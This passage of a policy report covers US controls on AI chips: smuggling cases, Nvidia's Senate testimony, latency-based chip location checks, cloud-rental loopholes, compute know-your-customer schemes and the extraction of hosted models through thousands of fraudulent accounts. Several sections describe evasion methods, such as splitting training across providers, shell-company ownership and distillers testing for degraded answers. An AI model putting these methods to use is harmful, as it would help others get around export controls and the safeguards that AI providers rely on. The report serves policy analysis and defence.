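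DayOne risked losing much more than Speedmatrix's rent. It wants to list its shares in the United States, and it is planning a 360-megawatt campus with the Australian company Firmus in Batam, Indonesia, that could receive up to 170,000 Nvidia chips. Speedmatrix's lease was a twentieth of that size. PartyGaming dropped its American gamblers in 2006 to protect its stock-market listing, and DayOne seems to be protecting its planned listing for the same reason.

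A data-centre operator is in some ways a good enforcer, because AI chips need a lot of electricity and cooling, so a tenant can't hide whether it is using them. A customer with 18 megawatts of capacity that draws almost no power for months either hasn't installed its chips or has sent them elsewhere. No rule seems to require landlords to report this. But losing DayOne as a landlord won't bring back any chips that have already left, and the operator of a Chinese data centre has no reason to evict anyone.

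### What Huang told the Senate

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him eleven days later. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren reminded him that he had earlier said Nvidia had no evidence of chips going to China, and accused him of misleading investors and the public. Huang denied lying and said he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

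Huang also said Nvidia had complied with every export control law and had never knowingly diverted anything. He blamed diversion further down the supply chain, "from our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but it and the Justice Department were still investigating.

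In his opening statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them. The legal meaning of knowledge is broader than belief, so his statement could be true even if Nvidia had broken the law because its staff ignored obvious warnings. Nothing made public so far shows that they ignored such warnings. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and stopped selling when the inspections went badly, which a company determined not to know would be unlikely to do.

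| Allegation | Public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed sent chips to China | Unused racks in Indonesia, described by an anonymous official | A chip that Megaspeed bought and somebody later found in China |
| Megaspeed supplied the Shanghai rack | The site's links to its founder | The name of Gigabyte's Malaysian customer |
| Megaspeed had a Chinese parent | Its origin as a spin-off of 7Road | An official finding about who owned it |
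| Nvidia knew | Billions of dollars in sales before June 2025 | Evidence of what its staff suspected at the time |

Nvidia's incentives are mixed. It earns more on these chips than Visa's banks ever did on fake pills, and a customer growing as fast as Megaspeed is very attractive to its sales staff. But when chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell the ones it withholds from a suspicious buyer to somebody else, so it loses fairly little by refusing. Since November, it has also stood to lose a great deal by selling to such a buyer.

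### How many chips get through

Court cases give firm numbers but cover little of the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips. Prosecutors said the shipping papers misdescribed the goods. Hsu's company was American, so the new exemption for American-owned buyers is less safe than it looks, although exporters using it will at least have to file a report.

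Singapore has charged a Chinese national over the purchase of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The article's headline calls the servers smuggled, but its text says only that the purchases were questionable and the servers may contain Nvidia chips. At eight chips per server, the total would be about 7,300. The accused hasn't been convicted, and the case is separate from the Megaspeed inquiry.

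The best-known estimate of the whole trade is from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2025 they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. They used reported smuggling cases and other public evidence, and had to make assumptions about how much smuggling went undetected.

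The range is wide because those sources can make the estimate too high or too low. A seller in Shenzhen who claims to have 2,000 chips may have none, and two reporters may unknowingly describe the same shipment. But the most competent smugglers never appear in the press. If the median is about right, Hsu's whole scheme amounted to less than 4% of one year's smuggling.

The estimate is also getting old. China can now buy some H200s legally, which should reduce demand for smuggled ones, but the ban on Blackwell gives smugglers a more valuable product. The range is too wide to tell from the totals whether the November rule has halved the trade, which is one of the better arguments for checking where the chips are.

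### Finding a chip by the delay in its reply

A location check uses the fact that a signal takes time to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long that took. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, and it has to go there and back, so:

*greatest possible distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2*

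A signal travels through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply in 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so the return trip over fibre takes at least 38 milliseconds, and the owner of a chip in Shanghai can't make it reply to a server in Singapore any faster. In practice it takes longer, because cables don't run straight and each piece of equipment on the way adds a small delay.

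| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply to Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | About 300 km | 3 ms |
| Jakarta | About 900 km | 9 ms |
| Sanya, in China's far south | About 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Shanghai | About 3,800 km | 38 ms |

The owner can add delay but can't remove it, so one quick reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a busy network or a bad route can make a chip in Singapore look as if it were in Shanghai. A sensible system would test many times and keep the fastest reply.

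The check also depends on where the measuring server is. A limit of 10 milliseconds excludes all of China if the server is in Singapore, but not if it is in Bangkok, which is only about 830 km from the southern tip of Yunnan province. A check on chips in Thailand would therefore need a stricter limit or a second server. A radio link could shorten the delay, because radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, about 50% faster than light in glass, but anyone is unlikely to build a chain of masts from Shanghai to Singapore to save a few milliseconds.

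There are several things this check would miss:

- **Chips that never answer.** Huang told the Senate that machines often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them. A boxed chip and a smuggled chip that its new owner keeps offline look the same from outside, so someone has to go and look.
- **A stolen key.** The check locates whatever holds the secret key. If someone managed to extract it, a different machine in Singapore could answer for a chip in China. Good hardware makes this very difficult, but the chip is in the owner's hands for years.
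- **Chips already sold.** Older ones may lack the necessary security features, and nobody can make a smuggler install an update.
- **The user.** A chip that really is in Malaysia passes the test even if a Chinese company is renting it.

Nvidia already has software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the committee it had developed and deployed to help detect smuggling. Installing it was optional when Nvidia first described it in late 2025. Honest cloud companies might install it to reassure Nvidia, but smugglers wouldn't volunteer, so Nvidia could make it a condition of the next sale. A customer who wanted more chips would then have to show where the last ones were, just as a bank can ask about earlier transfers before it handles a new one.

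### The Chip Security Act

A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some kind of check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the version introduced in May 2025 with the one the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the later text at length.

| Duty on the Commerce Department | May 2025 | March 2026 |
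|---|---|---|
| Require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Require reports when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or shows signs of tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Finish a study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Impose the stronger mechanisms | Must | May, within two years of the study |

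On the slowest timetable, stronger mechanisms would not become compulsory until about four years after the bill became law. Vendors will release and replace several generations of chips in that time.

The definition of a mechanism matters more than the dates. It can be a location signal, a physical inspection or a statement from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and Commerce chooses which. Gigabyte's Malaysian customer had already given a written assurance, so the law would add very little if Commerce accepted more of these. The text calls for "reliable verification", which gives Commerce good grounds to ask for more, but only "to the maximum extent practicable".

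Rehman also objects, fairly, that the inspections are only "periodic". An owner who knows the date can borrow machines to fill the racks or move suspicious ones out, so inspectors need to arrive unannounced. Combining inspections with the signal would be better than using either alone, because inspectors could first visit the chips that had stopped signalling.

The duty to report failures could be the most useful part of the bill, because chip diversion usually goes unnoticed and current rules don't require anyone to detect it. The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a register of where every exported chip is and who has it. Without a register, investigators will keep piecing together serial numbers from leaked Chinese documents.

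In July 2026, congressional leaders moved to add the bill to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They also moved to add the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

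Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle among the negotiators until he endorsed the measures on 3 December, the day Huang testified. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites Bloomberg as saying that the combined text could appear within days. As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was likely to become law, but both chambers still had to pass the combined text and the president had to sign it. The final wording could also differ from the March text.

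### Cost, security and foreign trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that compulsory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. But Nvidia's chief executive has told the Senate that the company is using a tool to do much the same thing as location checks, so it is hard to keep calling them infeasible.

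Sending a signal costs little compared with a chip that sells for $30,000 or more, and staff are the larger expense. If 2% of a million chips fail to respond in a month, someone has to follow up on 20,000 of them, most of which will be broken, unplugged or behind a strict firewall. This would burden small data centres more than Amazon. The November rule already puts them at a disadvantage, because an Indonesian venture ordering 150 chips now needs a licence while an American company building next door does not. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argues for leaving chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American industry.

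Security experts worry that any extra way to communicate with a chip is another way to attack it. The risk depends on which commands the chip accepts. A chip that only signs a random number and sends it back gives an attacker little to work with, although badly written software could still have security flaws. A chip that obeys shutdown orders would be far more dangerous, because a thief or hostile government with the right key could switch off chips in hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. Nvidia made a similar argument in August 2025, when it said that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them.

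The bill mainly requires verifying where chips are, and the passages Rehman quotes don't require anyone to build in remote disabling. But the bill leaves Commerce to define the "stronger mechanisms" later, and a future official could try to include remote disabling. Congress could rule this out in one sentence. The drawback is that the government could then locate a rack in Shanghai but not disable it, whereas Tether can make stolen tokens useless within an hour. The rack would keep running until somebody with authority in Shanghai unplugged it.

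Foreign buyers may not believe such a promise anyway. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Beijing has also called the three bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's objection is a weak privacy complaint, since the checks are meant for chips that should not be in China. But it could still influence a bank in Jakarta or a ministry in Brasília, which might reasonably ask why the US government should know where its computers are, and might look at Chinese-made chips instead.

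Letting outsiders examine the software would help with that. So would having the buyer's own government run the measuring server and share only whether a chip passed. A Malaysian agency, for example, would confirm that a chip was within 300 km of Kuala Lumpur without giving Washington the address. But the agency would have to be willing to report a local company that failed the test, and a government that wants more data centres may be reluctant to do that.

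## Cloud providers: renting controlled chips from abroad

A location check can't show who is renting a chip. For years, a company in Shanghai could usually rent an advanced chip in Malaysia legally, because American law restricted who could buy one but put few limits on who could rent one over the internet. A cloud provider is better placed than Nvidia to enforce limits on renting, because it deals with the customer for as long as the customer uses the chip. It meters the customer's use, bills monthly and can close the account in minutes.

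According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Chinese companies may be renting computing power equivalent to 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60% in 2026. The 670,000 figure is rough because it comes from unaudited reports of rentals, but it is nearly five times the median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024.

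### Why renting was not exporting

Export rules apply to things that move, such as a shipped chip or an emailed design. In 2009 BIS advised that selling computing capacity is a service, and that a provider doesn't export its computers by letting a foreigner use them. It published further opinions on cloud services in 2011 and 2014. IAPS says BIS still doesn't interpret its powers as covering the service itself.

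The distinction produces odd results. Suppose a Shanghai company wants 1,000 H100s for its office in Kuala Lumpur. It needs a licence because its headquarters are in China. That requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it on 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But until November 2026, a Malaysian company could usually buy the same 1,000 chips and rent them all to the Shanghai company without either firm needing a licence.

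### Two rentals in Southeast Asia

In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre (roughly 2,400 chips, at eight per server). The engineers trained a model there and took home a few hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's parameters.

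In November 2025 the newspaper reported a larger rental. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought 32 racks holding about 2,300 Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million, and installed them in Jakarta for a Shanghai start-up called INF Tech. Selling Blackwell chips to China was never legal. INF said it did no military research and followed American export rules, and nothing in the report suggested that the rental broke those rules.

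### Attempts to close the gap

President Trump signed the first measure on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The order was aimed at hackers who rented American servers under false names to attack American targets. It directed the Commerce Department to require US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities.

Commerce took three years to propose a rule. Its January 2024 draft would have required US providers to establish who their foreign customers were and who really owned them, and to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Because President Biden had by then signed an order on AI, the draft would also have required providers to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. The draft would not have covered the Jakarta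 rental anyway, because Indosat is not American and wasn't reselling an American company's service.

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the parameters of some advanced closed models. It sorted countries into three groups and capped chip imports for most of them, with larger allowances for data-centre operators that accepted security and reporting conditions. Industry and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 Commerce announced it would not enforce the rule.

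Under guidance it issued the same day, an exporter might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud provider if it knew the provider would train models for a Chinese company, but only if the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A start-up building a financial chatbot could keep renting chips. Exporters would also seldom know what a cloud provider's customers planned to do with their models.

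Customer checks returned in January 2026 as a condition of selling chips such as the H200 to China. The BIS rule requires the firm receiving the chips to screen its remote users, and the exporter to list any who are in, or have a parent in, China or seven other places. In June, members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspicious customers to Commerce (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). Reporting would be voluntary, whereas banks must report suspicious customers. A voluntary scheme would give honest providers some protection, but a provider that depends on Chinese customers for its income would have no reason to use it.

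The rule of 19 November 2026 finally restricted ordinary commercial renting, by regulating the chips instead of the rental. It applies once a data centre provides Chinese companies with the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. The 300 Malaysian servers would have been at about three times that limit if they held H100s, and the Jakarta racks would have been at roughly seven times the limit.

Morrison Foerster describes several features intended to prevent easy evasion of the rule. Data centres that share work over a network as a single unit count as one data centre. The rule also covers American chips in foreign-made servers, however small a share of the server they make up. It exempts commercial recommender systems, presumably the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, which gives customers a reason to describe their work as recommendation.

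BIS will have to enforce the rule, but it announced that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold could still change.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Act would add "remote access" to the activities Commerce may license under the main export control law, alongside exports and resales. It would not itself ban any rental. Commerce would write the rules after informing two congressional committees of the risk, the method and the likely economic effect, but the committees could not veto the rules. Violations would carry the same penalties as illegal exports, including up to 20 years in prison if wilful.

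According to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga supported the bill by telling the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Gabe Amo, a Democrat, also supported it but blamed Trump for withdrawing the diffusion rule without a replacement. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican cosponsor, told members that the bill covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the House text covered any "foreign person". The list of countries is in the Senate's version, which is narrower in most respects.

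| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people in or under the jurisdiction of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and companies with headquarters there |
| Services | Any network connection, including the internet | Rented infrastructure only |

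The House text applies only if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Without that condition, it would in theory cover an accountant in Toronto using ordinary office software on an American server. The text also covers negligent access, though criminal penalties would still require the same proof of intent as before.

The Senate's definition of services is too narrow. It covers "infrastructure", meaning that the customer rents bare machines and installs its own software. Many providers also sell a managed platform, where the customer uploads its data and code and the provider runs the machines. A Chinese developer could therefore need a licence to rent 5,000 chips directly but not to train a model on the same chips through a managed platform. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms while leaving out most finished software.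 The House text appears to cover finished software as well, which could give Commerce power over foreigners' use of hosted AI models.

The November rule already restricts renting, but it depends on an export, resale or transfer abroad, so it doesn't appear to reach a Chinese company renting chips that have never left the United States. The Act would reach those rentals and put Commerce on firmer legal ground. Morrison Foerster calls some of what the rule says about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable", and BIS had advised since 2009 that computing services were outside its rules. Tornado Cash's users won in 2024 by arguing that Congress had never given the Treasury the power it was using. Export law shields Commerce from most lawsuits of that kind, but a cloud company could still raise the argument if prosecutors charged it.

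By 4 December 2026 negotiators had agreed to put restrictions on remote access into the annual defence bill. Faisal says the restrictions are in the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban Blackwell sales to China, and that Senator Dave McCormick backs the language. They apply to Chinese AI companies using chips in overseas data centres, which sounds narrower than either version of the Remote Access Security Act. Congress had not yet published the combined text, so outsiders could not tell whether it gave Commerce a general power over remote access or only restricted this kind of rental.

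### Know-your-customer checks for computing

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that compute providers, like banks, establish who their large customers are and who owns them. The checks would apply above a threshold of computing high enough to exclude nearly everyone except the developers of the most advanced models, and the government would adjust the threshold as technology changed. Providers would keep records, report high-risk customers and refuse service where the government required it.

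The authors preferred this to relying on chip sales alone, because a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and stop it at any time. But closing an account after training has finished doesn't remove the model from the customer's hard drives, whereas Tether can still freeze stolen tokens days after a theft if the thief hasn't moved them. Someone therefore has to notice the training run while it is under way, and it may last only a few weeks.

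Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, asked what a provider could notice without reading customers' data. From running the service, it already knows who pays, which chips they use, for how long, and how much traffic passes between machines. Training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips busy day and night, with bursts of traffic as they exchange results. A chatbot serving the public is busier in the day and sends more of its traffic to the outside world. The provider can see these patterns even if the customer encrypts everything.

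The usage patterns of training and serving users are less distinct than they were in 2024. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt millions of problems and rewarding the good answers, and generating those attempts looks a lot like serving users. A customer could also deliberately vary its use. A provider can still count chips and hours reliably, but it should be less confident about what the customer uses them for.

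### Working out the size of a job

Chips and hours are enough to put an upper limit on a training run:

*operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds*

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and large training runs often achieve around 40% of that rate. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

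| Rental | Chip-hours | Likely operations, at 40% | Most possible, at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s for 30 days | 720,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 H100s for 90 days | 21.6 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 40,000 H100s for 90 days | 86.4 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

Even without knowing anything about the model, the provider can see that 1,000 chips for a month cannot come near 10²⁶. The middle row is less certain because H100s work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which would raise the maximum to about 1.6 × 10²⁶. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the training of its V3 model. A provider that didn't know which kind of number its customer was using would have to treat the rental as a possible breach.

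If the customer in the last row rents 10,000 chips from each of four providers, each provider sees a job of about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the threshold, and has nothing to report. The customer doesn't need to link the four sites if it is running separate experiments or generating training data. Training a single large model would require fast connections between the sites, which are difficult but possible to set up. Researchers at Epoch AI argued in 2025 that a developer could train one model across data centres thousands of kilometres apart.

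The obvious remedy is to lower the reporting threshold and have one agency add up the reports. If providers had to report anything above 10²⁵, all four would report this customer and the agency would find the full 1.2 × 10²⁶. To avoid being reported, the customer would have to split the work among at least 13 providers. The agency would also have to recognise that the four accounts have the same owner, so the ownership check is as important as the threshold.

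The November rule instead sets a threshold for the total computing power a data centre provides to all Chinese companies at one time, not for how much work they do over months. Ten Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit, but a single tenant with 750 would not, however long it stayed. DeepSeek reported that the main training of V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At that rate, 750 H100s would finish the same training in about five months without anyone needing a licence.

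V3 dates from the end of 2024, though, and 750 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The limit restricts renting much more at the scale IAPS describes. To rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s without any data centre exceeding the limit, Chinese companies would have to spread the work over almost 900 sites. ByteDance or Alibaba would struggle to stay below it, though a small developer probably could.

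### Small providers, shell companies and Chinese-owned clouds

Checking a customer's ownership properly takes trained staff. Amazon and Microsoft have them, but many of the newer companies that rent out AI chips ("neoclouds") have few employees and one or two dominant customers. Cost is a fairly weak excuse for not checking a large tenant. One that rents 750 H100s at $2 an hour per chip pays about $13 million a year, which would cover a very thorough check. The bigger obstacle is that the provider may not survive without that tenant. Some neoclouds may themselves be helping customers evade the rules, as US officials suspect of Megaspeed.

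According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that its neocloud customers outside the United States would have to install its chip-tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software should make it harder to hide missing chips, but to find out who is renting the chips that are still there, auditors would also have to compare the machines in use with the provider's contracts.

A shell company is harder to deal with than a low budget. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company behind the suitcases first rented its Malaysian servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore became stricter, the data centre asked for a different arrangement, and the company registered a Malaysian firm with three local directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Checking the directors' passports would have shown only that they were Malaysian. To identify the real customer,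 a provider would have had to ask who owned the holding company, and perhaps why the engineers came from Beijing.

Providers have evidence that banks lack: where users log in from, what language they use when they ask for help, and sometimes who visits in person. VPNs can hide login locations, and none of this evidence proves ownership. But because the export rules define knowledge broadly, a provider that sees several of these signs can't safely ignore them.

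Chinese-owned clouds need a different approach because they are unlikely to report Chinese customers to Washington. The rules deal with them mainly by requiring a licence before they can get advanced chips for their foreign data centres. A Chinese cloud can still lease machines from a local owner and rent them out again, so the owner sees one large customer instead of the dozens behind it. Under the November rule, an openly Chinese cloud gains little from doing this because everything it leases counts towards the limit, but the arrangement would be more useful if the company in the middle appeared to be Malaysian.

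### Training on many owners' machines

Some developers have tried to train models without a large cloud provider. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines belonging to contributors on three continents. In March 2026 a project called Covenant released a 72-billion-parameter model, and its contributors earned crypto tokens through the Bittensor network.

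The main obstacle is communication. The machines training a model must keep their copies of its parameters in sync. A copy of 72 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 144 gigabytes and takes about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the machines exchange results after every step, they spend over 99% of their time waiting. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that machines can work separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges with little loss of quality. With 500 steps between exchanges, they wait about a fifth of the time, and compressing the data reduces this further.

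The results are still small by the standards of the leading companies. Training effort is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter for each token (piece of text) the model reads. Covenant's model read about 1.1 trillion tokens, so it took around 5 × 10²³ operations. By the same method, DeepSeek's V3 took about seven times as many, and the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order are about 200 times as many.

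Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest of these networks had about one three-hundredth of the computing power of a leading AI data centre. It also found that decentralised training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against perhaps fivefold for the largest ordinary ones. At those rates the gap would close in about four years, but that is unlikely because growing from ten servers to 200 is far easier than growing from 10,000 to 200,000, and people who own that many advanced chips can already rent them out for ordinary money.

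A home computer can't hold a 72-billion-parameter model during training, so each contributor to these networks needs roughly a full server of data-centre chips. Many contributors presumably rent those chips from the same providers that regulators want to supervise. Owners also rent out spare machines in exchange for crypto on marketplaces such as Akash, but Akash listed only hundreds of graphics chips in 2025. A Chinese company that lost access to 10,000 chips in Johor couldn't replace much of that capacity through either the networks or the marketplaces. Both are more useful for adapting or running an existing model, which takes far less computing.

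### The industry's objections

Cloud companies have complained most about losing customers. When Commerce proposed identity checks in 2024, trade groups warned that foreign customers would move to providers that asked fewer questions, and an Oracle executive called the 2025 diffusion rule one of the most destructive ever to hit American technology. The argument was strong against the 2024 draft, which mostly did not cover foreign competitors, but it is weaker against the November rule, which applies to American chips whoever owns the data centre. A customer could avoid that rule only by finding a provider with non-American chips, and China's chip makers have had trouble supplying even their own market. The objection will become much stronger if their supply improves.

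Another argument is that America benefits from renting. The chips stay outside China, American companies earn money from them, and Washington could threaten to cut off the service in a crisis. Egan and Heim's case for supervising cloud access relies partly on the same point. But a developer keeps the models it trains before a cutoff, so the threat weakens with each one it finishes. A licensing system could preserve some of the advantage by approving harmless rentals, if Commerce had enough staff to identify them.

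Customers also worry about privacy, since a hospital or a rival AI company may not want its provider reporting on its work to the US government. A reporting threshold addresses most of this concern, because a hospital renting 50 chips would fall far below it, and a report on a larger customer would only need to list its name, owners, chips and hours. The House's version of the Remote Access Security Act gives less protection because it sets no minimum size and leaves the limits to the Commerce Department.

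Data-centre owners who followed the old rules have the strongest complaint. They bought chips legally, signed leases with Chinese tenants when BIS was still advising that computing services were outside its control, and in many cases borrowed against the rent. They now have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. That may be sensible compliance, but an operator trying to keep each site below the threshold would do the same, so BIS will have to decide which data centres are really separate.

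## Hosted AI models: account checks and payment networks

A Chinese developer that can't rent enough chips can still buy answers from a model that runs on another company's chips. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models on servers they control and sell access by subscription or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests directly. A cloud company mostly sees how many chips a customer uses and for how long. A model developer that sells directly also sees what the customer asks and can close the account in seconds, but it often can't tell who the customer really is.

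### What a developer can check

| Check | What it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Connections from a country the developer doesn't serve | The traffic arrives through a machine somewhere else |
| Ownership | Foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese company | A holding company hides the owner |
| Identity | People who open accounts under false names | A real person opens one for somebody else |
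| Payment method | Accounts that share a card | A reseller pays with its own cards |
| Usage | Thousands of similar requests on a narrow subject | A reseller mixes them with ordinary customers' requests |

Region checks did not stop Chinese companies from using Claude, Anthropic's model, through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places Anthropic doesn't serve, wherever the barred company operates. The ownership test was new, but OpenAI had already blocked API traffic from China in 2024, so Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) was not quite right to call this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China.

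No law required Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms, and it could have cost the company hundreds of millions in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). But Anthropic may lose more from a customer that copies its product than it earns from that customer, so it has a commercial reason to enforce the ban. Banks that handled spammers' sales never had such a reason to enforce rules against them. The ban also excludes firms with ordinary uses, such as a Chinese-owned toy company in Singapore that only wants help with its emails.

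### Distillation through 24,000 accounts

In the simplest version of distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions in a subject where its own model is weak, then trains its model to imitate the answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts, then reward the attempts that get high grades.

In February 2026 three American companies said others had distilled their models without permission. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Lawfare reported that Google had described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed account. It alleges that three Chinese developers made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about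 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

That averages about 700 exchanges per account. A programmer who uses Claude all day could make that many in a week or two, so most of these accounts would have looked unremarkable on their own. Anthropic says it found them by comparing accounts. Some accounts that it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. It traced these to particular researchers at the company, and matched data from other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic published a summary of this evidence but not the underlying records. It says other companies saw some of the same activity on their own systems.

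Closing the accounts did little, because resellers replaced them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, spread across Anthropic's own API and the cloud companies that also sell Claude. Accounts are therefore easy to replace, like a spammer's domain names and unlike a spammer's bank accounts. The developer also can't see the reseller's customers, which is the same problem that nested accounts created for American banks in the Huione case.

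Anthropic says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses them of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It says they used resellers, cloud companies, services that combine many models behind one account, and premium subscriptions shared among teams.

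The advisory is a warning, so it doesn't penalise the six companies or require anyone to stop serving them. Some of its details are also unclear. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3, but the dates still don't fit. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so Moonshot didn't need an account to learn from it.

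More worryingly, the agencies claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 only on 9 June 2026, and it was unavailable for much of that month. If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected the data within about ten weeks of access, a year after Anthropic's ownership rule and despite the extra detection Anthropic had announced in February.

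The agencies recommend that American developers look for suspicious accounts and share what they find with cloud companies and resellers. They also suggest that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so the answers are less useful for training. This may work better than closing accounts, since a reseller notices a closed account at once and replaces it. But the agencies say some distillers already test the quality of answers to detect this.

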